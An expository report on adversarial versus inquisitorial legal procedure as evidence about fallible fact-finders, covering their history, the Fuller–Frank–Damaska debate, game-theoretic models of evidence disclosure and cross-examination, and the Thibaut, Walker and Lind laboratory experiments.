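# Adversarial and inquisitorial legal procedure as evidence about fallible fact-finders

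## The two procedures and the problem of measuring accuracy

Courts have to settle disputed facts with the help of witnesses who forget, misperceive and sometimes lie, and legal systems have developed two broad procedures for doing this. In adversarial procedure, the parties gather and present the evidence, and a largely passive judge or jury decides. In inquisitorial procedure, an official, usually a judge, directs the inquiry and questions the witnesses. England, the United States and most countries that inherited English law use adversarial procedure. Inquisitorial procedure took shape in continental Europe and spread to much of Latin America, Africa and East Asia, and in most modern versions the parties also have lawyers. The fact-finder, under either procedure, is whoever decides what happened.

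The word "inquisitorial" goes back to medieval church courts. Until the late twelfth century, a European court could generally try someone only after an accuser had come forward. From 1198, Pope Innocent III allowed church judges to summon witnesses and open cases themselves, by *inquisitio*, Latin for inquiry. Secular courts on the Continent adopted the method, and the Holy Roman Empire wrote it into its criminal code of 1532. The English royal courts kept to formal accusation. Nineteenth-century codes then limited the powers of continental investigators and strengthened the rights of the defence. Some legal scholars find "inquisitorial" misleading as a name for the modern procedure and prefer "nonadversarial".

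Lawyers have argued since at least the early nineteenth century about which procedure gets the facts right more often. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham was otherwise a harsh critic of English law, but in 1825 he praised it for letting the parties examine witnesses. AI researchers have lately taken up the comparison because AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, copies the adversarial design.

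### One stabbing, two trials

Suppose two men quarrel in a tavern. One swings a bottle, and the other pulls a knife and kills him. The bartender, a stranger at the next table and a friend of the dead man each saw part of the fight. The man with the knife says he was defending himself.

In the American system, both sides would investigate this case. The police interview the witnesses and hand the results to the prosecutor. The defence lawyer makes her own inquiries. Professional standards require her to do so promptly, even if her client has admitted guilt to her, as the legal ethicist Monroe Freedman explains in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998). She may learn that the dead man had threatened her client a week earlier. She may also learn things that hurt her client, which she has no duty to volunteer.

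Each side then calls its own witnesses, often after rehearsing their testimony in a lawyer's office. The prosecutor takes the friend through his account in short questions, and the defence lawyer cross-examines him on how much he had drunk and where he stood. A jury of citizens with no legal training listens. The jurors have read nothing about the case beforehand and mostly cannot ask questions. The judge decides which evidence they may hear and instructs them on the law. A judge who questions witnesses too much risks a reversal on appeal. At the end the jury announces "guilty" or "not guilty", usually without reasons. In some cases a judge sits without a jury and decides the facts as well.

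The parties also control how much of the story the court hears. The defence may not raise self-defence, and the two sides may agree to leave out certain facts. If the defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence, as most convicted Americans do, no trial takes place.

In France, one official inquiry would cover the whole case, and for a killing an investigating judge would run it. This judge directs or supervises the pre-trial investigation and must look for evidence both for and against the suspect. The judge questions the three witnesses and the suspect, orders searches, and compiles the dossier, the written record of the investigation. The defence can request further investigative steps and appeal if the judge refuses. The case then goes to a court on which the investigating judge does not sit.

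*Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), by the comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaska, describes a typical continental trial. The judge has normally read the file, because nobody can question a witness usefully without some idea of the case and of that witness's part in it. Witnesses belong to the court, not to either side, and a lawyer who coached one would come close to committing a crime. The judge first asks a witness to tell his story in his own words, interrupting only to clarify a point or bring him back to the subject. The judge then asks questions, some of them to test the witness's credibility. Only after that may the prosecutor and defence counsel ask theirs, and by then, Damaska wrote, only "a few informational crumbs" remain. The lawyers argue over the evidence at the end, the defence speaks last, and the defendant may make a final statement.

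Professional judges decide the verdict, either alone or on a mixed panel where they deliberate and vote with lay judges. In Germany, two lay judges join one or more professionals in most serious cases. Continental courts generally have to give written reasons, separately for the facts and the law. A confession alone does not end the case, because the court must still look into every relevant fact within the charge.

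### Real systems are mixtures

Few actual trials match either description throughout. In a 1977 review of a book of experiments on trial procedure, the psychologist Diamond and the legal sociologist Zeisel called the European system "basically adversary". Prosecution and defence counsel oppose each other in continental criminal courts as they do in American ones. In both, the lawyers suggest most of the evidence and the judge has the last word on admitting it. Questioning differs more, but continental lawyers can always ask questions once the judge has finished, and a strong American judge will sometimes interrupt. Diamond and Zeisel concluded that the differences in practice are moderate, and faulted the experimenters for contrasting purer versions of the procedures than courts use.

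Damaska thought the manner of questioning mattered far less than two other contrasts: whether the court or the parties control which facts need deciding, and whether one state agency or two rivals collect the evidence. His account of how evidence is collected seems to conflict with Diamond and Zeisel's, but the two are compatible if continental defence lawyers mostly propose evidence without going out to find it. Research on France, Italy and Germany that Freedman cites suggests this is so. It found that defence lawyers there rarely investigated for themselves, and that when a client named a helpful witness, the lawyer would often just pass the name to the prosecutor or judge.

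Investigating judges also handle fewer cases than their fame suggests. French courts issued 1.1 million criminal rulings in 2005, while investigating judges took on only 33,000 new cases. Police officers under a public prosecutor handle the rest. Freedman argues that even when a judge nominally supervises, the file is little more than what the police have compiled. If he is right, the police often conduct in practice the inquiry that continental theory assigns to a neutral judge, just as police investigate in Ohio or Kent.

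Adversarial and inquisitorial systems have borrowed from each other. The German code has allowed cross-examination by the parties since 1877, though Damaska found that German courts did not use the provision. In Spain and Scandinavia, the parties did examine witnesses. Italy adopted a code in 1988 that combines elements of both models. New York City sends minor traffic violations to an adjudicator who also acts as prosecutor. The labels fit civil suits even less well. Cavallini and Cirillo, in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, point out that on the Continent only the parties can introduce facts into a civil case, while American judges have become more involved in managing complex litigation. A finding that "adversarial" courts do better or worse therefore means little unless we know which component differed: who searched for evidence, who asked the questions, what the fact-finder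 had read, or who decided.

### The case for partisans and the case against them

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known argument for adversarial procedure, and a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the country's law schools adopted it in 1958. Fuller argued that when a judge has to run the inquiry, a familiar pattern seems to emerge early from the evidence, and the judge labels the case accordingly. He attributed this to the demands of the inquiry rather than to laziness or prejudice, since an investigator needs a tentative theory to tell relevant testimony from irrelevant. But the theory persists, and the mind receives whatever contradicts it "with diverted attention". In the tavern case, a judge who has decided by the second witness that this was a drunken murder may barely register the stranger's remark about the bottle. Fuller thought that only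 argument from both sides could hold off this tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar".

Freedman separates this from his own claim, which is about the people who gather the evidence rather than the fact-finder. He argues that a skilled advocate on each side has a reason to find everything useful to that side, so together the two present the complete story. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a passive jury might keep an open mind to the end and still hear an incomplete story because the defence lawyer had forty other clients and never found the stranger.

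Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, made the classic attack on adversarial procedure in his book *Courts on Trial* (1949), in a chapter that contrasted "the fight theory" of trials with "the truth theory". *The value of truth* (Bankowski, 1981) describes Frank as worried about the unsatisfactory state of fact-gathering in trial courts. Frank complained that a trial lawyer aims to win, which often means keeping the court from seeing the facts clearly. The lawyer rehearses a friendly witness until the weak points disappear, rattles an honest but nervous witness until she looks like a liar, and surprises an opponent with evidence too late for anyone to check it. Frank compared such tactics to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation.

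Damaska restated the complaint in psychological terms, assuming that every lawyer behaves ethically. A witness who prepares with a partisan tends to fill gaps in memory with what the partisan seems to expect, and may later mistake the additions for real memories. Short, narrow questions keep the witness from mentioning things that neither side wants aired. Cross-examination can make reliable testimony look doubtful; Marvin Frankel, another federal judge and critic of partisan trials, called it a weapon "equally lethal for heroes and villains". A silent juror may badly need the answer to a question that no lawyer asks. Damaska also conceded Fuller's point that a judge who must know the case in order to question witnesses will form early hypotheses and favour what fits them. He thought it treacherous to call either method better on such grounds.

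The two camps disagree about which procedure puts more evidence before the court. Damaska guessed that inquisitorial procedure produces somewhat more, because the parties cannot bargain facts away, the investigating agency normally hands over everything it has found, and fewer rules exclude evidence. He added that this larger body of evidence might be less reliable. Freedman relies on the American jurist Benjamin Kaplan, who judged the search for facts in German civil courts "neither broad nor vigorous" and the American search more productive. But if Cavallini and Cirillo are right that a German civil judge depends on the parties for the facts, Kaplan's observation is weak evidence about how much an official with real powers of investigation would find. Neither Damaska nor Kaplan gave figures to support his view.

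### Why nobody can simply count the mistakes

We cannot compare the accuracy of the two kinds of court by counting the wrong verdicts in a large sample from each, because checking a verdict requires the ground truth, the real answer known independently of the verdict, and in most cases no one has it. The evidence that would show a defendant was innocent is usually evidence the court has already weighed. Damaska thought this problem so serious that actual courts could hardly be studied for accuracy at all. Freedman, who disagrees with him about much else, contrasts the court with the medical laboratory, where it eventually becomes clear whether a cure works.

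Conviction rates don't show which procedure is more accurate, because the two systems send different cases to trial. In France weak cases tend to drop out during the investigation, while many strong ones still go to trial. In the United States most strong cases end in guilty pleas, so juries see a more doubtful selection. Procedure can also affect who is charged. Freedman quotes the legal writer Jethro Lieberman, who held that the adversary system's great strength is that it discourages prosecutors from charging people they know to be innocent. That may be true, but charges that nobody brought leave no record to compare.

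Errors also come in two forms, false convictions of innocent defendants and false acquittals of guilty ones, and a procedure can reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose 80 of 100 defendants are guilty. One court convicts 76 of the guilty and 4 of the innocent, which makes 4 false acquittals and 4 false convictions. Another convicts 66 of the guilty and 1 of the innocent, which makes 14 false acquittals and 1 false conviction. The second court makes 15 errors to the first court's 8, but many people would still prefer to be tried there. The two courts may be about equally good at telling guilty from innocent and differ mainly in how sure they must be before convicting. Damaska insisted on this distinction. He noted that a procedure that resists a presumption of guilt will produce fewer false convictions, but that whether it reaches the truth more often is a separate question, and that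 how to divide the errors is a matter of values.

Calling a verdict "true" raises a further problem, because a verdict combines findings of different kinds and Damaska argued that "true" means something different for each. *External facts* are things a witness could have seen or heard, such as whether the dead man swung the bottle, how far apart the two stood, and who moved first. Findings about them are true or false in the ordinary sense. *Internal facts* concern the defendant's mind, such as whether he believed his life was in danger. The court has to infer them from outward behaviour, which makes the findings less secure, but there is still a fact of the matter. *Legal evaluation* asks whether the facts meet a legal standard, for example whether stabbing a man armed with a bottle was excessive. The answer can be correct or incorrect within a body of law, but evidence of what happened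 in the brawl could not settle it on its own.

The same brawl, with the same evidence, can pose a question of fact in one jurisdiction and largely one of evaluation in another, because the laws are worded differently. If the law forbids more force than the defendant himself thought necessary, the court must find out what he thought. If it forbids more force than a reasonable person would have thought necessary, the court must judge what conduct was proper.

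It is also hard for an observer to separate these findings afterwards. A jury's one-word verdict does not show them individually. A continental court's written reasons do separate fact from law, but Damaska warned that they may make the process look more orderly than it was. The judge, he argued, went back and forth between the two, since one cannot tell which facts matter without a legal rule in mind, or apply the rule without the facts.

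To have a known truth to measure against, Damaska proposed filming a staged crime and watching the film repeatedly to list everything an observer could have noticed. People who would serve as witnesses would then see the film. In the trials that followed, either the fact-finder or opposing lawyers would question them, and some fact-finders would be primed to expect guilt. Each fact-finder's written findings would be scored against the list, which would measure only accuracy about external facts. Damaska admitted that even this design was not neutral. Separating precise facts from the rest of the case distorts continental justice, which works from fixed rules, less than Anglo-American justice, in which judges and juries care more about the particular circumstances and what they add up to.

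## Formal models of partisan and neutral evidence gathering

The truth about Damaska's staged crime would be known because the crime would be filmed. Economists who model trials instead stipulate what happened, what each party can discover and at what cost, and what everyone wants. They then work out how everyone would behave and how often the decision would be correct. Their results hold only under the model's assumptions, and the one that needs most attention is how well the fact-finder understands the people who supply the evidence. Most such models use a Bayesian fact-finder, who starts with a probability for each possible truth, revises it correctly as evidence comes in, and takes into account that an interested party chose what to show her.

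### What a judge can infer from silence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model, a party can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose a plaintiff's loss is a multiple of $10,000, up to $100,000, and the judge knows he has a document that proves the amount. If he lost $100,000, he will show the document. A plaintiff who shows nothing must therefore have lost $90,000 or less, and one who lost exactly $90,000 will now want to show his document too, because otherwise the judge would group him with people who lost less. The same reasoning applies to $80,000 and so on down, until the judge can treat silence as an admission of the smallest possible loss. The judge therefore learns the true loss even without an opposing party.

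Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary in this way when the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If she lacks that knowledge, adding competitors does not generally fix the problem, but it does help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a two-sided lawsuit, a document that hurts one side helps the other, so if both sides hold every document, one side will want to produce each one, and the judge only has to read them. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, describe the unsophisticated decision-maker in this model as someone who learns information only if she receives it. A second party with conflicting interests makes that more likely.

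Kim (2016), in *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test*, points out that full revelation breaks down once a party may have found no evidence, because a plaintiff who has no document then looks the same as one who is hiding a document.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates for himself with one who listens to two self-interested parties. He showed that a fact-finder can learn something from a party's silence. He also found that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof to suit the case.

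In a simplified example, the plaintiff deserves to win half of 1,000 disputes, and any evidence is conclusive. Plaintiffs find it 80% of the time and defendants 30% of the time, and each side hides whatever hurts it. Neither side produces evidence in 450 cases. In 100 of these, the plaintiff deserves to win but has found nothing. In the other 350, the defendant deserves to win but has found nothing, and the plaintiff has either found nothing or hidden the evidence. The arbitrator should therefore rule against the plaintiff whenever neither side produces evidence, and he will make 100 mistakes. An arbitrator who investigates for himself and finds the evidence 55% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, has to guess in 450 cases and gets 225 wrong.

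The example also shows what Shin meant by increasing returns to a party's information. If defendants improve from 30% to 40%, no verdict changes. Each further ten points saves 50 errors only once defendants overtake the plaintiffs and the burden moves to them. An investigating arbitrator saves 50 errors with every ten points, whatever his starting level. In this simplified version, the two procedures produce the same number of errors if both parties are equally well informed, so the adversarial procedure's advantage comes from the difference in the parties' information. The arbitrator also has to know which side is more likely to have the evidence. If he puts the burden on the defendant by mistake, he makes 350 errors, far more than if he had investigated alone.

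Kim applied this reasoning to expert witnesses. A party with the burden of proof loses unless its expert produces favourable evidence, so it gains nothing by hiring one who would suppress unfavourable evidence. Experts in his model cannot fabricate results, so a biased expert and an honest one produce favourable evidence equally often, and the party may as well hire the honest one. The other party has more reason to hire a biased expert, because it wins if neither side presents evidence.

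### Why two advocates may search harder than one neutral agent

In the models so far, each party either has evidence or doesn't. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked who will make the effort to look for it. Their argument, as Beniers and colleagues set it out, fits the tavern killing fairly well. The court can convict of murder, acquit on grounds of self-defence, or choose a middle verdict such as manslaughter. It chooses the middle verdict if it has no evidence either way or strong evidence on both sides. Nobody can verify how hard an investigator worked, so any reward has to depend on the verdict.

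Suppose a search for evidence of murder and a search for evidence of self-defence each cost $1,000 and succeed 40% of the time. The court hires one neutral investigator and offers him a bonus for any verdict other than the middle one. With one search, he has a 40% chance of the bonus. With both, he has a 48% chance, because he earns it only if exactly one succeeds; two successes cancel out and lead to the middle verdict. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12,500 for him to make it. His expected pay is then $6,000 for work that costs him $2,000. If each search succeeded more than half the time, the second would lower his chance of a bonus, and no bonus would induce him to do it. A bonus for the middle verdict would not help either, since he could collect it without searching.

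Suppose the court instead hires two people and pays one only for a murder conviction and the other only for an acquittal. Each wins if his own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a probability of 24%. A bonus of about $4,170 is enough to make each of them search, and the expected cost of both searches is $2,000. A neutral investigator who has found evidence for one side would rather not look for evidence for the other, but each advocate wants to find the evidence for his own side.

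The parties to a real lawsuit face this kind of reward without anyone designing it, because the winner keeps the money or his liberty. The argument is weaker against an investigating judge, who earns the same salary however the case ends. It applies to him only to the extent that a clear result helps his career more than an unclear one. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, describe Dewatripont and Tirole's model as unusual because the decision-maker can commit in advance to payments based on the outcome.

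When Beniers and colleagues added time to the model, the advocates' advantage shrank. If one side finds strong evidence early, the other can at best win the middle verdict, and will stop searching unless that verdict is worth something to it. But paying for the middle verdict also rewards advocates who did nothing, so the court pays more for the searches than the work costs. Letting one side finish before the other starts solves this, because the court can then set the second advocate's reward in light of what the first one found. However, this makes the decision slower or the search less complete. In the experiments in *Information Gatekeepers*, people assigned to search for opposing sides behaved close to the theoretical predictions.

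Adding partisans does not always produce more evidence, though. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019), Kartik, Lee and Suen studied parties who start with different beliefs. Each party expects good evidence from any source to move others, on average, towards its own view. If disclosing evidence is expensive, a party that expects its opponent to disclose a lot will disclose less, so an additional party can leave the decision-maker worse off. If hiding evidence is expensive instead, each party discloses more when it expects its opponent to disclose more.

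### Exaggeration at a price

Witnesses and experts also distort the truth, which the models so far rule out. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) allows it. In this model, a plaintiff and a defendant both know the exact damages owed, while the judge knows only the average for such cases. Testifying has a fixed cost, and misstating the damages adds a cost equal to half the square of the distance from the truth, on the assumption that documents become harder to produce, and experts more expensive, the further a story departs from the facts.

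Suppose the defendant owes 10 on average and testifying has a fixed cost of 2, both in thousands of dollars. If the defendant really owes 11, neither side testifies, since the most the plaintiff could gain is 1, and the judge awards 10. When the true amount is more than 2 away from the average, the side it favours testifies and exaggerates in its own favour. A plaintiff owed about 12.4 claims 13, and one owed 14.05 claims 15. The exaggeration never quite reaches 1, because beyond that point another dollar of it would cost more than it could bring in. The judge expects the exaggeration, works out the true amount from the claim, and awards it. The two sides never both testify. The court makes errors only when neither side testifies, and the money spent on exaggeration is wasted because it doesn't mislead the judge.

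In the inquisitorial version, the judge decides whom to hear, and the parties must testify when called. Emons and Fluet chose this definition to fit civil courts of the kind Cavallini and Cirillo describe. If the judge calls both parties, she averages their claims and the exaggerations cancel. Each party also exaggerates less, because the judge gives each claim only half the weight. With their cost function, the total cost of exaggeration falls from 0.5 when one party testifies to 0.25 when both do, but the judge must weigh that saving against the second party's fixed cost.

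The inquisitorial procedure does better than the adversarial one if accuracy matters very little, because the judge can then refuse all testimony, or if it matters a great deal, because she can require it. In between, the adversarial procedure does better, because the parties spend money only where the true figure is far from the average and an uninformed award would be badly wrong. Emons and Fluet's 2011 version gives the same ranking when exaggeration is impossible. But in that version, if exaggeration is expensive and the fixed cost is low, the inquisitorial judge does better whatever the value of accuracy, because she can call both sides.

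It may be unrealistic to expect the judge to work backwards to the exact truth. In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2022) also studied two opposed parties who share the same private information and can misreport it at a cost. He concluded that there are equilibria in which the decision-maker learns everything, but that they are not plausible.

### Estimates from extremes and estimates from averages

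Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat the trial as a statistical estimate that costs money to produce. The parties are better informed than any outsider, while an idealised inquisitor has the advantage of neutrality. The adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence. The inquisitorial court uses the mean of the evidence collected. Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither regime dominates the other.

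The following illustration is this report's own, not Kobayashi and Froeb's. Suppose a court must decide what share of the blame for an accident belongs to the defendant. Each item of evidence suggests a share between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the right answer is the centre of that range, 0.5. In an adversarial trial, the plaintiff presents the highest item he can find, the defendant presents the lowest, and the court takes the midpoint. An inquisitorial judge averages all the items.

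If both sides pick from the same pool of ten items, the midpoint has a variance (its average squared distance from the truth) of about 0.0038, less than half the 0.0083 for the average of all ten. The midpoint is more accurate even though the adversarial court discards eight of the ten items, because the highest item nearly always falls close to 1 and the lowest close to 0. Together these two locate the centre of the range very well, while the items in the middle mostly add noise.

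The result depends on the evidence having values with sharp limits and many items near those limits. If the items followed a bell curve, where extreme values are rare and erratic, the midpoint between the highest and lowest of ten items would have nearly twice the variance of their average.

The result also depends on the common pool. If each side instead finds five items of its own and neither sees the other's, the highest of five is a less reliable guide to the upper limit than the highest of ten. The variance of the midpoint rises to about 0.0099, which is worse than the 0.0083 for the average of all ten items. With eight items a side, the midpoint again has the slightly lower variance, at 0.0049 against 0.0052.

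Neither estimate has favoured one party so far, but the midpoint does when the evidence is lopsided. If every item in the common pool is squared, 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.9 becomes 0.81. Most items then point to a small share of the blame and a few to a large one, and the true mean is one third. The ten-item midpoint averages 0.42, because the plaintiff needs only one unusual item to raise it and the court never learns how unusual that item was. More searching increases the bias, and with 100 items the midpoint averages 0.49. The plain average stays centred on one third.

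Unequal budgets also produce bias, even when the evidence is symmetrical. If the items are unsquared again and the plaintiff searches eight while the defendant can afford only two, the plaintiff's best item averages 0.89 and the defendant's 0.33, so the midpoint averages 0.61 when the truth is 0.5. In this case, more searching reduces the bias. With 80 items against 20, the same four-to-one ratio, the midpoint averages 0.52, because even the poorer side's best item is then close to its limit. On these assumptions, whether the weaker side can afford a decent search matters more than whether the two budgets match.

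A court can be biased even if it weighs each side's interpretation against all the evidence. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that hears an interpretation of the evidence from each party and picks the one under which the evidence seems more likely. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. The resulting decisions favour the party whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. Unlike the bias from lopsided evidence, this bias disappears as evidence accumulates or as the court gets better at judging how well each interpretation fits.

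### Cross-examination with and without a reply

The parties in the models so far cannot question each other's witnesses. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Fluet and Lanzi (2026) quote him in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, but show that cross-examination can make decisions worse, even when the judge is a perfect Bayesian who fully understands the cross-examiner's strategy.

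In their main numerical example, the plaintiff has the burden of proof and the two sides start with equal chances of being right. One piece of evidence always exists, and it points the right way 70% of the time. Half the time there is also a second, conclusive piece. Each side decides how much to spend on searching. A side whose search succeeds finds all the evidence that exists and may withhold some of it, but cannot forge any. If the plaintiff presents only the weaker item and the defendant presents nothing, the judge cannot tell whether the weaker item is all there is. The plaintiff may be hiding a conclusive item that favors the defendant, whose own search failed. Without cross-examination the judge rules for the plaintiff, because concealment is not likely enough to change her mind.

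The defendant's lawyer can now question the plaintiff to suggest that he is hiding something. Harsher questioning makes more plaintiffs fail, both those who are hiding something and those who are honest. The lawyer wants as many failures as possible, but if every plaintiff failed, the judge would learn nothing from a failure and would ignore it. He therefore makes the questioning as harsh as he can while a failure is still enough to persuade her. At that point, a failure leaves her belief at exactly 50%, and she finds for the defendant because the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

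At 50%, though, a ruling for the defendant is as likely to be wrong as a ruling for the plaintiff would have been, so mistakes that favour the defendant replace an equal number that favoured the plaintiff. If both sides searched as hard as before, the judge would be right as often as without cross-examination.

But both sides search less. The defendant can now attack the plaintiff's evidence without finding any of his own. The plaintiff has less reason to look for evidence when even an honest presentation may fail. As a result, the judge has less evidence and decides correctly less often.

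Fluet and Lanzi found that the remedy is redirect examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions after the cross-examination. If the cross-examiner's question was so broad that it made many honest answers look evasive, the second lawyer can ask a follow-up that separates the two. The cross-examiner foresees this and asks only questions whose results will hold up on redirect. In the model, the judge learns exactly what she would have learned by asking the questions herself, given the same range of questions. On this point, the continental judge who examines the witness and the American pair of lawyers do equally well.

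The table gives their numerical example. They also tried a second set of possible questions, which made both honest and dishonest plaintiffs look guilty more easily.

| Procedure | Chance that plaintiff's search succeeds | Chance that defendant's search succeeds | Honest plaintiffs who fail questioning | Concealing plaintiffs who fail questioning | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
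| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross and redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| Second set of questions, cross only | 76.3% | 13.3% | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
| Second set of questions, cross and redirect | 82.7% | 38.4% | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

A judge with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85% of the time. Even with redirect, questioning witnesses raises accuracy by 0.6 points in one case and lowers it by 0.8 in the other. The plaintiff still searches somewhat less than he would without any questioning, and that can outweigh what the judge learns from the answers. Fluet and Lanzi chose the parameters behind these figures, so the sizes matter less than the order. They say the ranking is the same if the cross-examiner never attacks a plaintiff he knows to be honest.

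The model's main limitation is that nobody in it can lie. Witnesses answer each question truthfully, and the only possible misconduct is leaving something out. Advocates of cross-examination value it largely for exposing invented stories, and the model's results are not evidence for or against that benefit.

### Who pays for the search

*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. It nevertheless concludes that the inquisitorial procedure may be the better choice, because the state then controls all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, what a defendant can spend depends mainly on his wealth, which can lead to too little investigation, a higher social cost and large inequalities between defendants.

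This finding qualifies Dewatripont and Tirole's result, which assumes that an advocate who wants to search can always pay for it. A defendant who cannot afford an investigator may have a strong incentive to search and still find nothing. A legal system could keep the advocates and fund the defence, so the finding concerns funding at least as much as procedure.

### When the fact-finder does not discount

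Several of these results fail if the fact-finder takes the evidence at face value. In the example based on Shin's model, the arbitrator made only 100 errors because he drew the right inference when both sides were silent. If he had treated their silence as uninformative and tossed a coin, he would have made 225, as many as the arbitrator who investigated alone. The judge in Emons and Fluet's adversarial trial would award too much or too little if she believed the one party who testified. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, a judge who gave too much weight to a witness's stumbles would let the cross-examiner get away with even harsher questions.

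Other results require much less of the fact-finder. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, if two opposed parties both hold all the evidence, the judge only has to look at what they give her. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates search harder because of how the court pays them, and in the version Beniers and colleagues describe, they cannot conceal what they find. In Emons and Fluet's model, an inquisitorial judge who calls both sides can reach the right answer by averaging their exaggerated claims.

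*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) gives the most optimistic result for ordinary jurors. The jurors in its model treat the evidence as a random sample, although each side has selected what suits it, and they start with prior beliefs that favour one party. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, provided that both sides choose to produce evidence.

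A simple calculation suggests how partisan evidence gathering can lead a naive jury to the right conclusion. Suppose that 60% of the available items of evidence favour the plaintiff, and that both sides pay the same to examine each item. On average, the plaintiff has to examine about 1.7 items to find one he can use, and the defendant 2.5, so favourable evidence is cheaper for the plaintiff and he presents more of it. If the jury goes by each side's share of the items presented, and each side stops when another item would cost more than the votes it would win are worth, the plaintiff presents three items to the defendant's two. The jury correctly concludes that 60% of the evidence favours the plaintiff. If the jurors initially lean towards the defendant, the plaintiff has reason to present more items and the defendant fewer, until the jurors' initial leaning and the evidence together bring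 them back to 60%.

This correction depends on equal costs and equal stakes. Suppose each item costs the defendant twice as much to examine as it costs the plaintiff. The defendant stops sooner, so the jury sees three items for the plaintiff to every one against and puts the figure at 75%. If the defendant brings nothing, the jurors see only evidence for the plaintiff and don't know that anything is missing. A more sophisticated jury could allow for the difference in costs only if someone told it about that difference.

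## The experiments of Thibaut, Walker and Lind

Economists can assume how a fact-finder thinks, but it takes experiments to find out how people behave. John Thibaut, a social psychologist, Laurens Walker, a law professor, and E. Allan Lind, a graduate student, all at the University of North Carolina, were among the first to compare the two procedures in a laboratory. Their experiments of the early 1970s formed the core of *Procedural Justice* (1975), the book that Diamond and Zeisel reviewed.

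### Judges who expected the defendant to be guilty

Thibaut, Walker and Lind designed their experiment, published in 1972, to test Fuller's argument that hearing two partisans keeps a judge from making up his mind too soon. The case was a tavern fight in which a man who had been attacked hit back hard. The experimenters wrote fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that he had acted in lawful self-defence and half suggesting that he had not. College students played the judges. The experimenters first read half the students a series of cases in which similar conduct had mostly turned out to be unlawful, so that these students would expect the defendant to be guilty.

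Some of the judges then heard all fifty statements from one presenter, an arrangement that represented inquisitorial procedure. The others heard them from two students at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", each of whom read the 25 statements that helped that side. In both versions the judges heard one set of statements and then the other, and the experimenters varied which set came first.

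Using two presenters instead of one made no statistically significant difference to judges without the planted expectation. Judges who expected guilt convicted more often overall, but significantly less often after hearing two presenters than after hearing one. This gap was widest halfway through, when they had heard only the statements against the defendant.

Diamond and Zeisel suggested as an explanation that judges may expect slanted statements from a speaker they know represents one side, and discount them, but may accept the same statements uncritically from someone who seems neutral. If so, ordinary people do some of the discounting that the economists' ideal fact-finder does, at least when the speaker's interest is obvious. The experimenters did not test this explanation directly.

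The experiment fits Fuller's argument less well than it first appears to. Fuller worried about the theory an investigator forms while collecting evidence, but these students got their expectation from other cases, before hearing anything about this one. That is closer to a worry of Bentham's, quoted by Damaska, that judges who see criminals all day come to believe readily in crime and so lean against the accused.

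Damaska accepted the result but denied that it had much to do with finding the truth. In a trial, witnesses contradict each other, and the court has to work out whom to believe. The student judges heard fifty statements that they had no reason to doubt and had only to decide whether the conduct was lawful, which he thought was more like hearing closing arguments than hearing evidence. The case also had no right answer to check the verdicts against, so the students who followed their expectation and convicted may have been correct, and those who resisted it mistaken.

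Damaska also objected that the judges in both versions sat and listened, so the experiment left out whatever advantages inquisitorial procedure gains from an active judge. The experimenters had recognized this problem but still thought their version was a considerable step towards the pure type. Damaska was also suspicious of the even split between the statements. He compared the judges to Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equal haystacks and needs a push to move. When the evidence balances exactly, even a weak expectation may settle the verdict. He thought that if the experimenters had told the judges to convict only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, the difference between one presenter and two might have disappeared.

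Damaska reads the experiment as showing only that, in close cases, two opposed summaries of established facts protect a defendant from a presumption of guilt better than one summary does. That matters to any court whose judges see hundreds of similar defendants, but the experiment could not count the false acquittals that such protection might cause.

### Partisan and neutral investigators

A year later, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied an earlier stage of the process, the search for evidence. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, they set out to test Freedman's claim that a partisan on each side brings out the complete story.

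They recruited 104 first-year law students to play lawyers in a case very similar to the earlier one. In it, two old friends, Adams and Zemp, who had been gambling heavily together, met in a tavern to talk things over. Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The students used points to buy facts about the case in five rounds, and could buy as many as they liked. Each new fact cost more than the last, to imitate the rising effort of a real investigation, and the students believed their leftover points would affect their pay. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

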